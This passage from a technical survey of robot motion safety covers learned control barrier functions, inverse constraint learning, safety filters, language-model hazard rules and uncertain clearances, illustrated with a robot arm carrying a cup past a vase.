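With k = 1 per second, an arm 0.80 m away and moving at 1 m/s has h = 0.25 and must brake at 1.5 m/s² or more. At 0.55 m, h is zero and the arm must brake at its full 2 m/s². With k = 4, it would not yet have to brake at 0.80 m, so k determines how early the arm must start braking. A safety filter can find the smallest correction to a planner's command that satisfies the same condition.

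### Learning the function from recordings

A valid h is hard to write down for a robot with many joints. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, learn one from recorded states and commands. Their method needs the robot's dynamics but no cost function, because the demonstrator only has to be safe, not efficient. The method does not infer the clearance. An engineer must already know the rule to leave out recorded states too close to the limit.

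The method draws a small ball of radius ε around each recorded state and joins the balls into one region. It then surrounds this region with a thin layer and treats the layer as unsafe. Much of the layer may in fact be safe, but nobody demonstrated anything there. Finally, an optimiser looks for the smoothest h that satisfies three conditions:

h(xᵢ) ≥ γ_safe at the recorded states

h(xᵢ) ≤ −γ_unsafe at points sampled from the layer

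dh/dt + α(h(xᵢ)) ≥ γ_dyn at each recorded state, under the recorded command

The γs are positive margins. The negative layer keeps the region where h is positive inside the demonstrated region. The derivative condition applies to the demonstrator's own command, so meeting it proves that a suitable command exists.

These conditions cover only the sampled points, but the robot will also visit the states in between. The proof therefore needs a *Lipschitz constant* L, a limit on how much h can change per unit of distance. Suppose the cup moves so slowly that only its position matters, h changes by at most 1 per metre, and γ_unsafe is 0.05. If every point in the layer is within 4 cm of a sample, h is at most −0.05 + 0.04 = −0.01 throughout the layer. In general, every point in the layer must be less than γ_unsafe/L from a sample. Similar limits apply to γ_safe and γ_dyn, but for γ_dyn the constant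 limits how fast the whole derivative condition changes from state to state.

The conditions can conflict, because h has to fall from γ_safe to −γ_unsafe between the recordings and the layer, but not too steeply. Robey and colleagues therefore stop requiring h ≥ γ_safe at recorded states that are too close to the layer. With both margins at 0.05 and L = 1, this exempts every recorded state within 10 cm of the layer. This makes h smoother but may make the region smaller.

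The derivative condition also affects which recordings are useful. A command that moves the robot back towards the interior raises h and easily satisfies the condition, so Robey and colleagues advise demonstrators to show how to move away from the unsafe set. But the KKT method needs recordings in which the robot reaches the limit. An engineer who wants to learn both the clearance and the barrier function may need both kinds of recording.

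A layer on every side would also confine the robot to the places where someone recorded it. The paper partly avoids this restriction because a robot cannot reach the vase from the far side of the table without crossing the ring around the vase where h is positive. The open table is therefore safe without a negative layer of its own, as long as the ring has no gaps.

Robey and colleagues checked every condition of their proof in a two-dimensional example. The samples were about 0.017 apart in the demonstrated region and 0.033 apart in the layer. The true rule allowed each coordinate to reach 1, but the region they learned and proved safe was a ring with an outer radius of about 0.4, because the recordings went little further. Enlarging it would require more recordings.

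Their other example had six state variables and two simulated aircraft that had to stay 0.5 units apart. One set of demonstrations came from a controller that already used a hand-derived barrier function, and the other from people playing a web-based game. A neural network trained on either set steered the aircraft apart for every starting position tested, though the hand-derived function let them pass closer to each other. The team trained the network with penalties for breaking the conditions but did not verify the full proof for it, so the evidence for safety in six dimensions comes from simulated flights.

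### Measurement errors and camera images

Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, drop the assumption that the robot knows its dynamics and state exactly. They require

(dh/dt predicted by the model) + α(h) − (allowance for model error) − (allowance for measurement error) ≥ 0

The measurement allowance is the largest possible error in the estimated state, multiplied by how fast the rest of the expression changes with the state. In the braking example with k = 1, a 2 cm error in the distance gives an allowance of 0.02. At a measured 0.80 m and 1 m/s, the required braking rises from 1.5 to 1.54 m/s². At a measured 0.55 m it rises to 2.04 m/s², which is more than the arm can deliver, so the old h is no longer valid and the learner has to find a more cautious one. If the errors are large enough, no valid function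 may exist.

The method also finds unsafe examples differently, because it is hard to sample a layer around a region with many dimensions. The new algorithm finds the 200 nearest neighbours of each recorded state, then counts how often each state appears in the other states' lists. States at the edge of the data appear in fewer lists, and the algorithm labels a state unsafe if its count falls below a threshold. In the driving tests, the team set the threshold so that 40% of the recorded safe states were labelled unsafe.

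Those tests used CARLA, a driving simulator. The learned function controlled only the steering, while a built-in controller handled the speed. The state had four variables: the car's speed, an internal variable of the speed controller, the sideways distance from the intended path, and the heading error. The demonstrations came from an automatic controller with access to the exact state, driving a left turn on one course.

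When given the exact state, the learned controller caused one collision in the trial runs on a second, unseen course. In another version, an 18-layer image network used dashboard camera images to estimate the sideways distance, while the car still received the other three variables directly. The controller's performance then fell further below that of the automatic demonstrator, which still received the exact state.

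The team set the camera's error allowance at 0.1, but the guarantee holds only if the error stays below that value for every image the car might see, which agreement with the training images cannot establish. In the journal version, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2024) write that the conditions were difficult to satisfy all at once in CARLA, so they adjusted the settings until the car behaved satisfactorily. The CARLA results therefore test a method inspired by the proof rather than the proof itself.

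### Why a learned constraint can include the braking distance

Both of these methods start from a known rule. Inverse constraint learning, which includes the multi-task game of Kim and colleagues, tries to recover an unknown one. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* argues that when this kind of learning succeeds, it recovers the backward reachable tube instead of the rule.

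A demonstrator who never breaks the rule also never enters the tube, because a violation would then be unavoidable. "Stay out of the unsafe set" and "stay out of the tube" therefore allow the same safe behaviour and have the same best policies, so no recording of safe behaviour can distinguish between them. For example, a demonstrator who always keeps this arm at least 0.30 m from the vase will never be recorded with it 0.40 m away and moving towards the vase at 1 m/s, even though the rule permits a distance of 0.40 m.

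The next step shows which of the two a learner will choose. As described earlier, an unconstrained policy with some randomness visits every reachable state, and the learner fits a classifier to separate this policy's states from the demonstrator's. The best possible classifier gives each state the score

log(how often the policy visits it / how often the demonstrator visits it)

The score is infinite in every state the demonstrator never visits. If the demonstrator visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally, the tube is exactly the set of states with infinite scores.

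That condition is hard to meet. The proof meets it by assuming that the demonstrator also acts with some randomness. It also assumes a perfect classifier that can represent any function of the state. Real recordings come closer to this coverage when they include many tasks. With only one task, the learner may produce the overly strict constraint described earlier.

The result also depends on the form of the learned constraint. A constraint on distance and speed can represent the tube, but a clearance alone cannot, because it has no speed term. The KKT method accounts for the dynamics separately, so it can recover the 0.30 m rule itself when its assumptions hold. An engineer can then work out the tube for any arm from that rule.

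The researchers tested the paper's argument on two simulated cars that had to avoid a circular obstacle of radius 1. The agile car could adjust its speed and turn at rates of up to 1.5, and the less agile one at up to 0.7. For each car, the researchers collected about 200 demonstrations from trained policies and applied Kim and colleagues' method. They also computed the true tubes on a grid. The less agile car had the larger tube, and each learned constraint resembled the tube of the car that produced the demonstrations. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the demonstrations.

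This also explains why earlier work seemed to recover the rule itself. Many studies used agile robots, which can stop or turn almost instantly, so the tube is hardly larger than the unsafe set.

### Moving a learned region to another robot

Suppose a learner recovers the tube of the arm that brakes at 2 m/s², and an engineer copies it to two other arms. At 1 m/s, the correct braking points are:

| Braking rate (m/s²) | Correct braking point (m) | Braking point in the copied tube (m) |
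|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.425 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

With the copied envelope, the stronger arm needlessly loses 12.5 cm of usable space. The same envelope is dangerous for the weaker arm, which stops 5 cm from the centre of the vase if it starts braking at 0.55 m.

The danger depends on how the weaker arm uses the copy. A filter that starts braking at the copied edge will fail. A planner that looks far enough ahead, using the weaker arm's own dynamics, will predict entry into the forbidden region and brake sooner. In this example it would start at 0.80 m, which is the correct distance. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* assumes this kind of long-term planning, and so describes the drawback of transfer as excessive caution, not collisions. The stronger arm cannot recover its lost space this way, because planning cannot make a forbidden state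 available.

To recover the underlying rule, the paper suggests collecting demonstrations from robots with different dynamics, learning a forbidden region from each, and forbidding only the states that fall in every region. With the arms that brake at 2 and 4 m/s², the combined limit at 1 m/s would be 0.425 m, and stronger brakes would bring it closer to 0.30 m. Slow movements provide similar information, because at 0.2 m/s the original arm's tube ends only 1 cm outside the 0.30 m limit.

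When the robot stays the same, learning the tube is an advantage because the tube already includes the braking distance. An engineer can use the learned tube to train a barrier function without first specifying the unsafe set.

### Labels from inverse constraint learning

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, do this with two neural networks. One learns which states are unsafe, and the other turns these labels into a barrier function. The method needs the robot's dynamics, safe demonstrations, and a *reference controller* that performs the task but ignores safety. Training repeats these steps:

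1. Run the reference controller in simulation and label each state with the constraint network.
2. Train the barrier network to be positive on states labelled safe, negative on those labelled unsafe, and to satisfy the derivative condition on safe transitions.
3. Run the reference controller again, with the barrier function correcting its commands.
4. Train the constraint network to separate the resulting states from the demonstrated ones.

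In the vase example, the reference controller would drive the cup straight through the vase. The demonstrator's detour shows which of the controller's states to avoid, as in Kim and colleagues' game.

To save time in the tests, the program trained the barrier network only once, at the end. Until the last round, it instead tried a grid of possible commands and, among those that did not lead to a forbidden state, chose the one closest to the reference.

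Yang and Sibai compared three sources of labels: the edge of the recordings, as in Lindemann and colleagues' method; their own learned constraint; and the true safety labels. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision or other failure, then the percentage that reached the goal.

| Robot | State variables | Edge of recordings | Learned constraint | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
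| Point robot | 2 | 0.0 / 9.8 | 0.0 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car at fixed speed | 3 | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 75.0 / 0.0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

The edge method avoided every collision with the point robot but wrongly marked part of the demonstrated space as unsafe, so the robot seldom reached its goal. With the pendulum, it labelled even states near the goal as unsafe. Another baseline, iDBF, marks a state as unsafe if it results from an action the demonstrator was unlikely to take. iDBF crashed the quadrotor in 65.7% of runs.

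Much of the quadrotor's 17.1% failure rate came from the learned labels, since the same kind of network failed in only 1.5% of runs with the true labels. The shortcut also contributed. Without it, failures fell to 9.3% and successes rose to 87.6%, though training took about 25% longer. A valid barrier function would have prevented all these crashes, except any caused by the gaps between control updates, so the learned filter is useful but doesn't guarantee safety.

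The tests also suited the method well, because the demonstrations came from controllers that departed from the reference controller only where safety required it. A person might leave the reference path out of habit, and Yang and Sibai note that the learned region then becomes too cautious. Performance was highly sensitive to the threshold score above which a state counts as unsafe, which they set between 0.3 and 0.6 depending on the robot. They suggest choosing the threshold by a search on validation data. But if that search compares collision rates, someone must already be able to recognise a collision, and the method is meant for cases where the unsafe states are hard to specify.

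### Which conditions an engineer can check

Some of the conditions for a valid barrier function are easy to test in any number of dimensions, because a computer can quickly evaluate h and its derivative at every recorded state. Checking the conditions at states between the recorded ones is difficult.

Covering a region at a fixed spacing takes exponentially more samples as dimensions are added. With 20 samples along each axis, the totals are:

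| System | State variables | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues' fully checked example | 2 | 400 |
| Car in CARLA | 4 | 160,000 |
| Two aircraft | 6 | 64 million |
| Seven-jointed arm, with joint speeds | 14 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Demonstrations help because they concentrate on the part of the space that the task uses, but they don't remove the exponential growth.

The Lipschitz constants can also be hard to bound. For functions built from a fixed set of waves, Robey and colleagues give a formula for a bound. For a neural network, finding the exact constant is NP-hard, and the simplest bound, which multiplies the norms of the weight matrices, is very loose. Tighter bounds exist for h, but the derivative condition also requires a bound for the gradient of h. The only general method Robey and colleagues knew of was to sample the gradient after training, which can miss the steepest point.

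*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) reduces both problems with a simpler function. It divides the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, with a data point at each corner. The function is linear within each triangle, so its steepness is known exactly. If the safety condition holds at the corners with enough margin, it holds throughout the triangle. The required margin grows with the size of the triangle, the steepness of the function, and the Lipschitz constant of the robot's motion.

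This method needs no equations of motion and finds the safe region and the barrier function together, using sparser data than a uniform covering requires. However, it needs a reliable upper limit on how sharply the robot's motion can change, and recorded steps from all over the region, not just along a demonstrator's paths. Strong and colleagues demonstrate it only in two dimensions. *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (2026) avoids hand-crafted barrier functions and uses a supervisory controller to change commands that would violate a constraint.

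For the vase, using fewer variables may be the most practical way to get a region that an engineer can check. The braking function depends only on the cup's distance and approach speed, however many joints the arm has. Lindemann and colleagues simplified the driving problem similarly by replacing the car's position on the map with its position relative to the lane. But the braking function protects the vase only if the arm can slow the cup at 2 m/s² in every posture and with every load it might carry. An engineer can test this on the arm without any demonstrations.

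## Using the envelope to limit the planner's actions

An engineer can enforce a learned rule inside the planner or in a safety filter that checks the planner's commands. The table compares four common arrangements.

| Where the rule acts | What goes in | What comes out | If nothing is permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling planner | Random candidate postures | A path through permitted postures | The search reaches its time limit without a path |
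| Trajectory optimisation | A cost, a robot model and the rule as a hard inequality | An efficient permitted trajectory | The solver fails, and the robot needs an older plan or a relaxed rule |
| Mask on a learned policy | The policy's possible actions | A choice among the permitted ones | No action remains, so the designer must supply a backup such as braking |
| Filter after any planner | One proposed command and the current state | The same command or a nearby permitted one | The robot brakes, or breaks the rule as little as possible |

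A sampling planner, such as the one in the robot bartender test, only needs a yes or no for each posture, so it can use almost any learned rule. But nothing rechecks the finished path if someone moves the vase afterwards.

Trajectory optimisation can respond to such changes by replanning several times a second, but then the solver may fail while the robot is moving. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which plans for a robot balancing on a ball, has two fallbacks. If the solver doesn't converge, the robot keeps its previous plan, which met the rule for the obstacle positions predicted at the time. The planner also adds *slack*, a variable that measures how far a plan breaks the rule, and penalises it heavily. Slack above zero means the planner could not meet the hard rule.

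Whether this penalty is linear or squared affects the clearance. In the original vase example, let σ be the amount by which the squared distance falls short of d². With a penalty of 100σ, the waypoint stays at 0.30 m, because 100 exceeds the threshold of 2 found earlier. With a penalty of 100σ², the lowest-cost waypoint is only 0.283 m from the vase, even though the full clearance is achievable. *ElastiQP* (2026), which presents a solver for fast robot control, reports a similar effect in larger problems. A squared penalty led to small violations of 29 constraints when only one was in conflict, whereas linear penalties relaxed the problem as little as possible. Solvers without any relaxation failed, and some took dangerously long to report the failure.

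For learned policies, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares masking with *replacement*, which swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, and *projection*, which moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. Replacement performed best on the paper's benchmarks. Projection puts the action on the border of the safe set, where a small numerical error can make it unsafe, so the paper suggests aiming slightly inside the border. Rezaee and Yadmellat's driving planner worked much like a mask and sometimes had no permitted path left.

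### The barrier-function filter

A filter after the planner doesn't need to know how the planner works. Suppose the planner commands a velocity u_plan for the cup, n is the direction from the vase to the cup, and h = distance − 0.30. The filter solves a *quadratic program*, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

minimise ‖u − u_plan‖²

subject to n · u ≥ −k·h

Since n · u is the speed at which the distance grows, the constraint is the barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −k·h from the previous section. With k = 1 per second, the approach speed in metres per second can never exceed h in metres:

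| Distance to vase (m) | h (m) | Highest approach speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

For example, if the cup is at (0, 0.50) and the planner commands (0.30, −0.60) m/s, the filter returns (0.30, −0.20) m/s. It reduces the approach speed to 0.20 m/s and does not change the sideways speed. If the commanded approach speed is 0.10 m/s, the filter leaves the command unchanged.

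This h was unsuitable in the previous section because the arm needed time to brake. It works here because the command sets the velocity directly. That assumption is realistic only if the arm can slow down as fast as the filter requires. A cup moving at the speed limit must decelerate at k²h. At 0.50 m with k = 1, that is 0.20 m/s², well within the earlier arm's braking limit of 2 m/s². With k = 4, the speed limit at 0.50 m rises to 0.80 m/s and the required deceleration to 3.2 m/s², which exceeds the arm's limit.

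*Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (2026) points out that a robot that controls its velocity directly can satisfy every such constraint by standing still, as long as it starts inside the safe region. The program therefore always has a solution. This is no longer guaranteed if the robot has momentum or the object moves.

Slack then keeps the program solvable, but it does not let the robot brake harder. The arm that is 0.40 m from the vase and approaching at 1 m/s will cross the limit however heavily the filter penalises slack. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) makes this point about robots with limited deceleration and shows how to choose a larger margin in advance. In *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026), the filter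 for each uncrewed boat adds slack only to the constraints that cause the conflict, and the high penalty on slack makes the boat return quickly towards safety.

According to *Constrained Flow Matching via Lagrangian Dual Flows* (2026), a filter's need for slack indicates that the function is not a true barrier function for the problem. An engineer should therefore record every use of slack.

### SECURE

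Most of the methods so far learn only from safe behaviour. *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents SECURE, a system in which people also show the robot what they consider too close. SECURE learns a safety function from these examples and uses it to correct a policy trained on demonstrations of the task.

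In the coffee-serving version, the person first guides the robot's arm through the task. The robot then holds the cup still while the person moves their own arm around it, showing which positions feel safe and which feel too close. The person also tilts the cup to acceptable and unacceptable angles. The unacceptable examples are *near-dangerous* states, which the robot would have to pass through before it could cause harm, so nobody has to risk a collision.

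These labels give upper and lower bounds on the clearance without any assumption about efficiency. If a person accepts 0.45 m and rejects 0.35 m, the clearance lies between the two, whatever path the person would have taken.

SECURE trains a neural network h to be positive on the safe examples and negative on the near-dangerous ones. A *shield* then checks the policy's actions:

1. It draws a batch of actions from the policy and predicts the next state for each.
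2. It keeps the actions that satisfy (h(next) − h(now))/Δt + α(h(now)) ≥ 0.
3. If enough actions pass, it averages them. The robot carries out the average if that also passes, and otherwise the passing action closest to it.
4. If too few pass, it widens the spread of the random draws, mainly along directions that lead towards danger, and tries again. The wider spread also includes actions that lead away from the danger.

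The check in the third step is necessary because an average of safe actions can be unsafe. If half the actions steer left of the vase and half steer right, their average heads straight for it.

Training determines only the sign of h, so some states may have no action that passes. The published algorithm would then keep drawing new batches, because it has no fallback. Yang and colleagues describe SECURE's safety as empirical, not guaranteed.

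SECURE trains its policy with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. The table compares SECURE with that method used without a shield. For each, it gives the percentage of runs that completed the task, then the percentage that became dangerous.

| Task | Without shield | SECURE |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car among 16 moving cars | 46.8 / 75.4 | 49.2 / 4.2 |
| Simulated arm pushing a top-heavy block | 52.9 / 31.3 | 96.6 / 0 |
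| Real arm cutting food beside a person | 80 / 100 | 90 / 0 |

The cutting test had only ten runs per method. A robot that touched the person's arm in a quarter of runs would still have about a 6% chance of completing all ten without touching it. Yang and colleagues also report strong results in the simulated tasks with up to half of the safety labels wrong. If half the labels were wrong at random, they would carry no information, so it is unclear how much those results depend on the learned function.

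Twelve people, ten of them men, took part in the user study. Each gave five task demonstrations. The robot then replayed the movement and paused at four points for the safety demonstrations. The session took less than an hour. In a second session, participants fetched a book and turned to certain chapters while the robot served the coffee.

The study varied two things: whether the policy learned from one person's data or everyone's, and whether the safety function did. Each participant experienced all four combinations three times and rated every run. These are the average ratings:

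| Policy data | Safety data | Task (of 105) | Safety (of 42) | Perceived safety (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 73.3 | 31.3 | 33.2 |
| Own | Everyone's | 77.1 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| Everyone's | Own | 81.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| Everyone's | Everyone's | 73.6 | 35.3 | 35.8 |

Participants gave the highest ratings to a shared policy with a personal safety function. But when the policy was personal, they preferred the shared safety function. None of the differences was statistically significant. The study had no condition without a shield, so it cannot show how much the shield improved the ratings.

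The comments are clearer evidence for personal limits. One participant described the personal function as "exactly how I defined my comfort zone". With the shared function, one person felt the robot was aiming the cup at their face, while another found it too cautious even at a large distance.

### From one vase to other fragile objects

A clearance learned from one vase may not suit the next object, partly because objects differ in size. If the original vase has a radius of 0.06 m, a clearance of 0.30 m from its centre leaves 0.24 m of free space. Around a vase with a radius of 0.15 m, the same clearance leaves only 0.15 m. An engineer can correct this by requiring 0.24 m from the surface instead, which raises the clearance from the larger vase's centre to 0.39 m. This doesn't account for fragility or contents, although people in the experiment described earlier gave a full glass more room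 than an empty one.

Another approach is to look up the clearance, as in *GenerativeMPC* (Fernando, Altamirano Cabrera and colleagues, 2026). A *vision-language model*, which processes images and text together, identifies the object and checks whether a person is present. A registry supplies a rough fragility label. The system then finds the most similar case in a store of validated settings, which include a speed limit and a clearance.

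If no stored case is similar enough, the robot keeps its last validated settings. This could be dangerous if it has just handled a steel jug and the next object is a crystal glass. Falling back on the most cautious settings in the store would be safer.

The retrieved clearance also has a calculated minimum:

(person's speed + robot's speed) × delay + braking distance + sensing margin

For a person walking at 1.6 m/s and a robot moving at 0.10 m/s, with a delay of 0.16 s, the formula gives 0.272 + 0.010 + 0.100 = 0.382 m. For a stationary object, it gives 0.126 m. It accounts for speed and sensor errors but has no term for fragility.

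In the navigation tests, the robot stayed outside its chosen distance from a stationary person in every trial, but took 46 seconds to reach the goal instead of 32. Fernando and colleagues did not test whether a clearance that suits one fragile object also suits another.

*Failing Gracefully* (2026) proposes that vision-language models could estimate the material and fragility of unfamiliar objects. Turning these estimates into distances would still require demonstrations with at least two objects of different fragility.

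### Rules from language models

Language models are more useful for deciding which objects need a rule. In Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, a robot builds a 3D map of labelled objects, and a program queries GPT-4o about each one. For a cup of water and a laptop, GPT-4o outputs that the cup must not pass above the laptop, that the robot should approach the laptop cautiously, and that it must not rotate the cup. The program fits a smooth shape around the laptop and the space above it, then adds the shape to a barrier-function filter. The caution rule makes the robot approach the boundary more slowly, and in one demonstration it reduced the highest permitted approach rate to a quarter.

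On a test set of more than 50 constraints, the model found 99% of the correct ones when the program queried it about each constraint separately, but only 60% of its answers were correct. When the program requested all the constraints at once, these figures fell to 78% and 29%. The team adjusted the final prompt using validation data, so performance in a new kitchen may be worse.

The filter had no violations in 40 human-controlled runs. With a filter that only prevented collisions, a cup of water violated the rules 65% of the time in a scene with books. The lack of violations shows that the filter enforced the model's constraints, but the model may still have missed hazards.

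*Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) also lets the model reject a task, such as putting a metal cup in a microwave. Given an image of the scene, the system rejected all 96 dangerous requests and none of the 183 acceptable ones. Given a text description instead, it wrongly rejected 54 of the 183.

For the accepted tasks, the program marks hazardous regions in 3D and steers the held object around them. In three simulated tasks with avoidable hazards, it finished safely in 58% to 80% of runs, compared with 0% to 10% for ordinary obstacle avoidance. On a real arm, it finished safely in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten. The team used GPT-4o, which missed 7.5% of hazards in a preliminary test, while GPT-6 missed 3.8% but cost over four times as much.

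People can also state the rules themselves. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) uses a language model to convert an instruction such as "keep 0.25 m away from cars" into a form with a field for the distance. The model did this correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. In ten simulated runs with instructions about keeping a distance, the robot obeyed in all ten and reached its goal in eight.

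*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses natural-language instructions to update a backward reachable tube. When someone tells the robot to avoid an area marked by caution tape, a vision-language model draws a box around the area in the camera image. The program projects the box onto the floor and recalculates the tube, starting from the old tube to save time.

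In two simulated homes, a planner that received the new region but had no filter failed to avoid it, while a robot with the filter stayed out. The planner treated the region as a penalty and ignored disturbances, so this test does not show that a filter is better than a planner with hard constraints. In another test, an instruction arrived too late for the robot to avoid a forbidden mat completely, but the filter steered the robot off the mat as fast as possible.

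*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains one network to handle many instructions. The network receives camera images, the instruction and the robot's posture, and estimates how safe a proposed action is. If the estimate is too low, the filter samples other actions and, from those that pass, picks the one closest to the proposed action. The table gives collisions, then task success, over 50 scenes. For wiping, success is the share of the dirt removed.

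| Task | No filter | Filter with cameras | Filter with exact object positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 76% / 100% | 46% / 40% | 46% / 60% |
| Wiping | 84% / 62% | 72% / 6% | 48% / 9% |

The filter reduced collisions, but many remained, and the robots completed much less of their tasks. The filter also worked less well with unfamiliar objects. In tests that drove the arm towards a forbidden object, replacing the training objects with new ones raised the collision rate from 26% to 52% in pick and place, and from 38% to 56% in wiping.

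### Words and demonstrations as sources of numbers

None of these language-based systems learns from behaviour how much room an object needs. Brunke and colleagues' filter takes the boundary from the shape fitted to the object. Tabbara and colleagues use the same minimum distance for every object. In Feng and colleagues' system, a person can state the distance, but if the instruction is only "stay away from chairs", the language model has to supply it.

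Wording can also change the size of a forbidden region. In one of Santos and colleagues' simulated homes, "floor mat and weights" produced a region 0.83 times the true area, while "exercise station" produced one 4.04 times as large.

Demonstrations can show that someone keeps 0.30 m from a vase, but only if the person had a reason to go near it, whereas a language model can identify the danger of carrying water over a laptop without anyone demonstrating it. An engineer could therefore ask a language model which pairs of objects need a rule and use the KKT method to find the distances. This would also shorten KCL's list of candidate rules. For hazards that the demonstrator never approached, the engineer would still have to choose the distance.

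### When the robot stalls

A filter can protect the vase and still leave the robot stuck. Suppose the cup starts at (−1, 0), the goal is at (1, 0), and the planner always commands a velocity straight towards the goal. The filter slows the cup as it nears (−0.30, 0), where the permitted command closest to the planner's is to stop. The cup could move sideways, but that would be a larger correction, and the filter always makes the smallest one. If the cup starts slightly to one side, the planner's command has a small sideways component at the boundary, and the cup slides around the vase.

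*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that a filter around a single round obstacle always creates such a stopping point when the original controller is linear. At best, the stopping point is unstable, so the robot leaves it after any small disturbance. The paper's initial controller had a stable stopping point that trapped the robot from a range of starting positions. After training, every path shown reached the goal. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) notes that filters can also cause endless loops or paths that grow without limit.

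One remedy is to give the planner the same rule as the filter. Feng and colleagues' planner searches for a route around the forbidden region, and the filter corrects errors along the way. The filter still prevented the robot from reaching its goal in up to 20% of runs, depending on the type of instruction. *FORMULA* (2026), a method for teams of robots, detects when safety constraints have nearly stopped a robot and temporarily shifts its target without changing the safety rule.

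### When learned rules conflict

Together, two clearances can block a gap that either one alone would leave open. If the cup must stay 0.30 m from a vase and 0.20 m from a sugar bowl, it cannot pass between them when they are 0.45 m apart. The robot can still stop safely and look for another route.

Stopping doesn't help if a person reaches towards a cup that is already at the vase's limit. The rule for the person then requires the cup to back away, but the rule for the vase forbids it. If both rules have slack with linear penalties and the cup can't escape sideways, the solver breaks the rule with the lower weight. The engineer can protect the person by giving the rule for the person the higher weight. The engineer has to make this choice because recordings in which people obey both rules don't show which one they would break first.

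Brunke and colleagues reduced the risk of conflict by turning the tilt limit into a penalty, so the cup can exceed the limit. Tabbara and colleagues used filters that each enforce a single rule. When several filters act at once, the robot takes the action proposed by the one with the lowest safety estimate. This action deals with the most urgent danger but may break another rule.

### When the camera misses the hazard

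A filter cannot protect a vase that is missing from its map. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues' system takes one image at the start, so if someone moved the vase later, the system would not detect the change. Updates also take time. In one of Santos and colleagues' simulations, recalculating the tube took 3 seconds, during which a robot at its top speed of 1 m/s could travel 3 m.

Vision-language models are not yet reliable enough to detect failures on their own. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven of them on images from simulated tasks. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected only 56% of the failures.

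Inaccurate outlines can also make a robot too cautious. Feng and colleagues compared their detailed outlines with the boxes from Santos and colleagues' method. When the robot was told to avoid a region, marking that region too large kept it from reaching its goal in 45% of runs with boxes and 5% of runs with detailed outlines.

A robot can allow for some of these errors by enlarging its margins or by treating unknown objects cautiously. Fernando and colleagues' robot uses the same settings for an unknown object as for a person. The robot in Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, combines many observations by counting how often each patch of floor looks safe or unsafe. It enters a patch only if the share of safe observations is high enough. For example, 18 safe observations and two unsafe ones give a share of 0.9.

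Repeated observations help less when the model makes the same mistake each time. If it fails to recognise a wet-floor sign in one image, it will probably fail in the next. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore use a lower detection probability than they would for independent images and set aside part of the permitted risk for scenes where the model cannot recognise the hazard at all.

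## Planning and asking for demonstrations when the clearance is uncertain

Recordings often narrow a clearance to a range rather than a single value. Suppose a person carries the cup through (0, 0.30), at a cost of 2.18, and an engineer assumes this cost is up to 2.6% above the minimum for paths that obey the rule. Then only paths that cost less than about 2.125 are certain to break the rule, so the clearance d could be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.30 m.

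A planner can prepare for the worst case and pass at 0.30 m. It can also accept a chosen probability of breaking the rule, which requires a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible values of d. If all values from 0.25 to 0.30 m are equally likely, a path at distance r breaks the rule with probability

(0.30 − r) / 0.05

A path at 0.29 m therefore breaks the rule with probability 0.2. On an open table this risk isn't worth taking, because the path's cost is only 0.5% lower than that of the path at 0.30 m. But if shelves confine the waypoint to within 0.28 m of the vase, the worst-case planner finds no path, while a path at 0.28 m obeys the rule with probability 0.6.

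The remaining option is to gather more evidence. If the engineer asks the person whether 0.275 m is acceptable, either answer halves the range.

The clearance is unknown but fixed, so ten trips at 0.29 m either all obey the rule or all break it. The probability of at least one violation in ten trips is therefore 0.2, the same as for a single trip. If the risk on each trip were independent, it would be 0.89.

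### From demonstrations to a belief

*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* extends this reasoning to rules with many parameters. Its method starts from the KKT conditions and looks for the set F of all parameter values that explain the demonstrations, rather than a single value.

The solver searches for the largest box of parameter values that fits inside F. It writes each parameter as a centre plus or minus a half-width s, and requires the conditions to hold throughout the box. For the vase, the two limits become

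centre + s ≤ 0.30

centre − s ≥ 0.25

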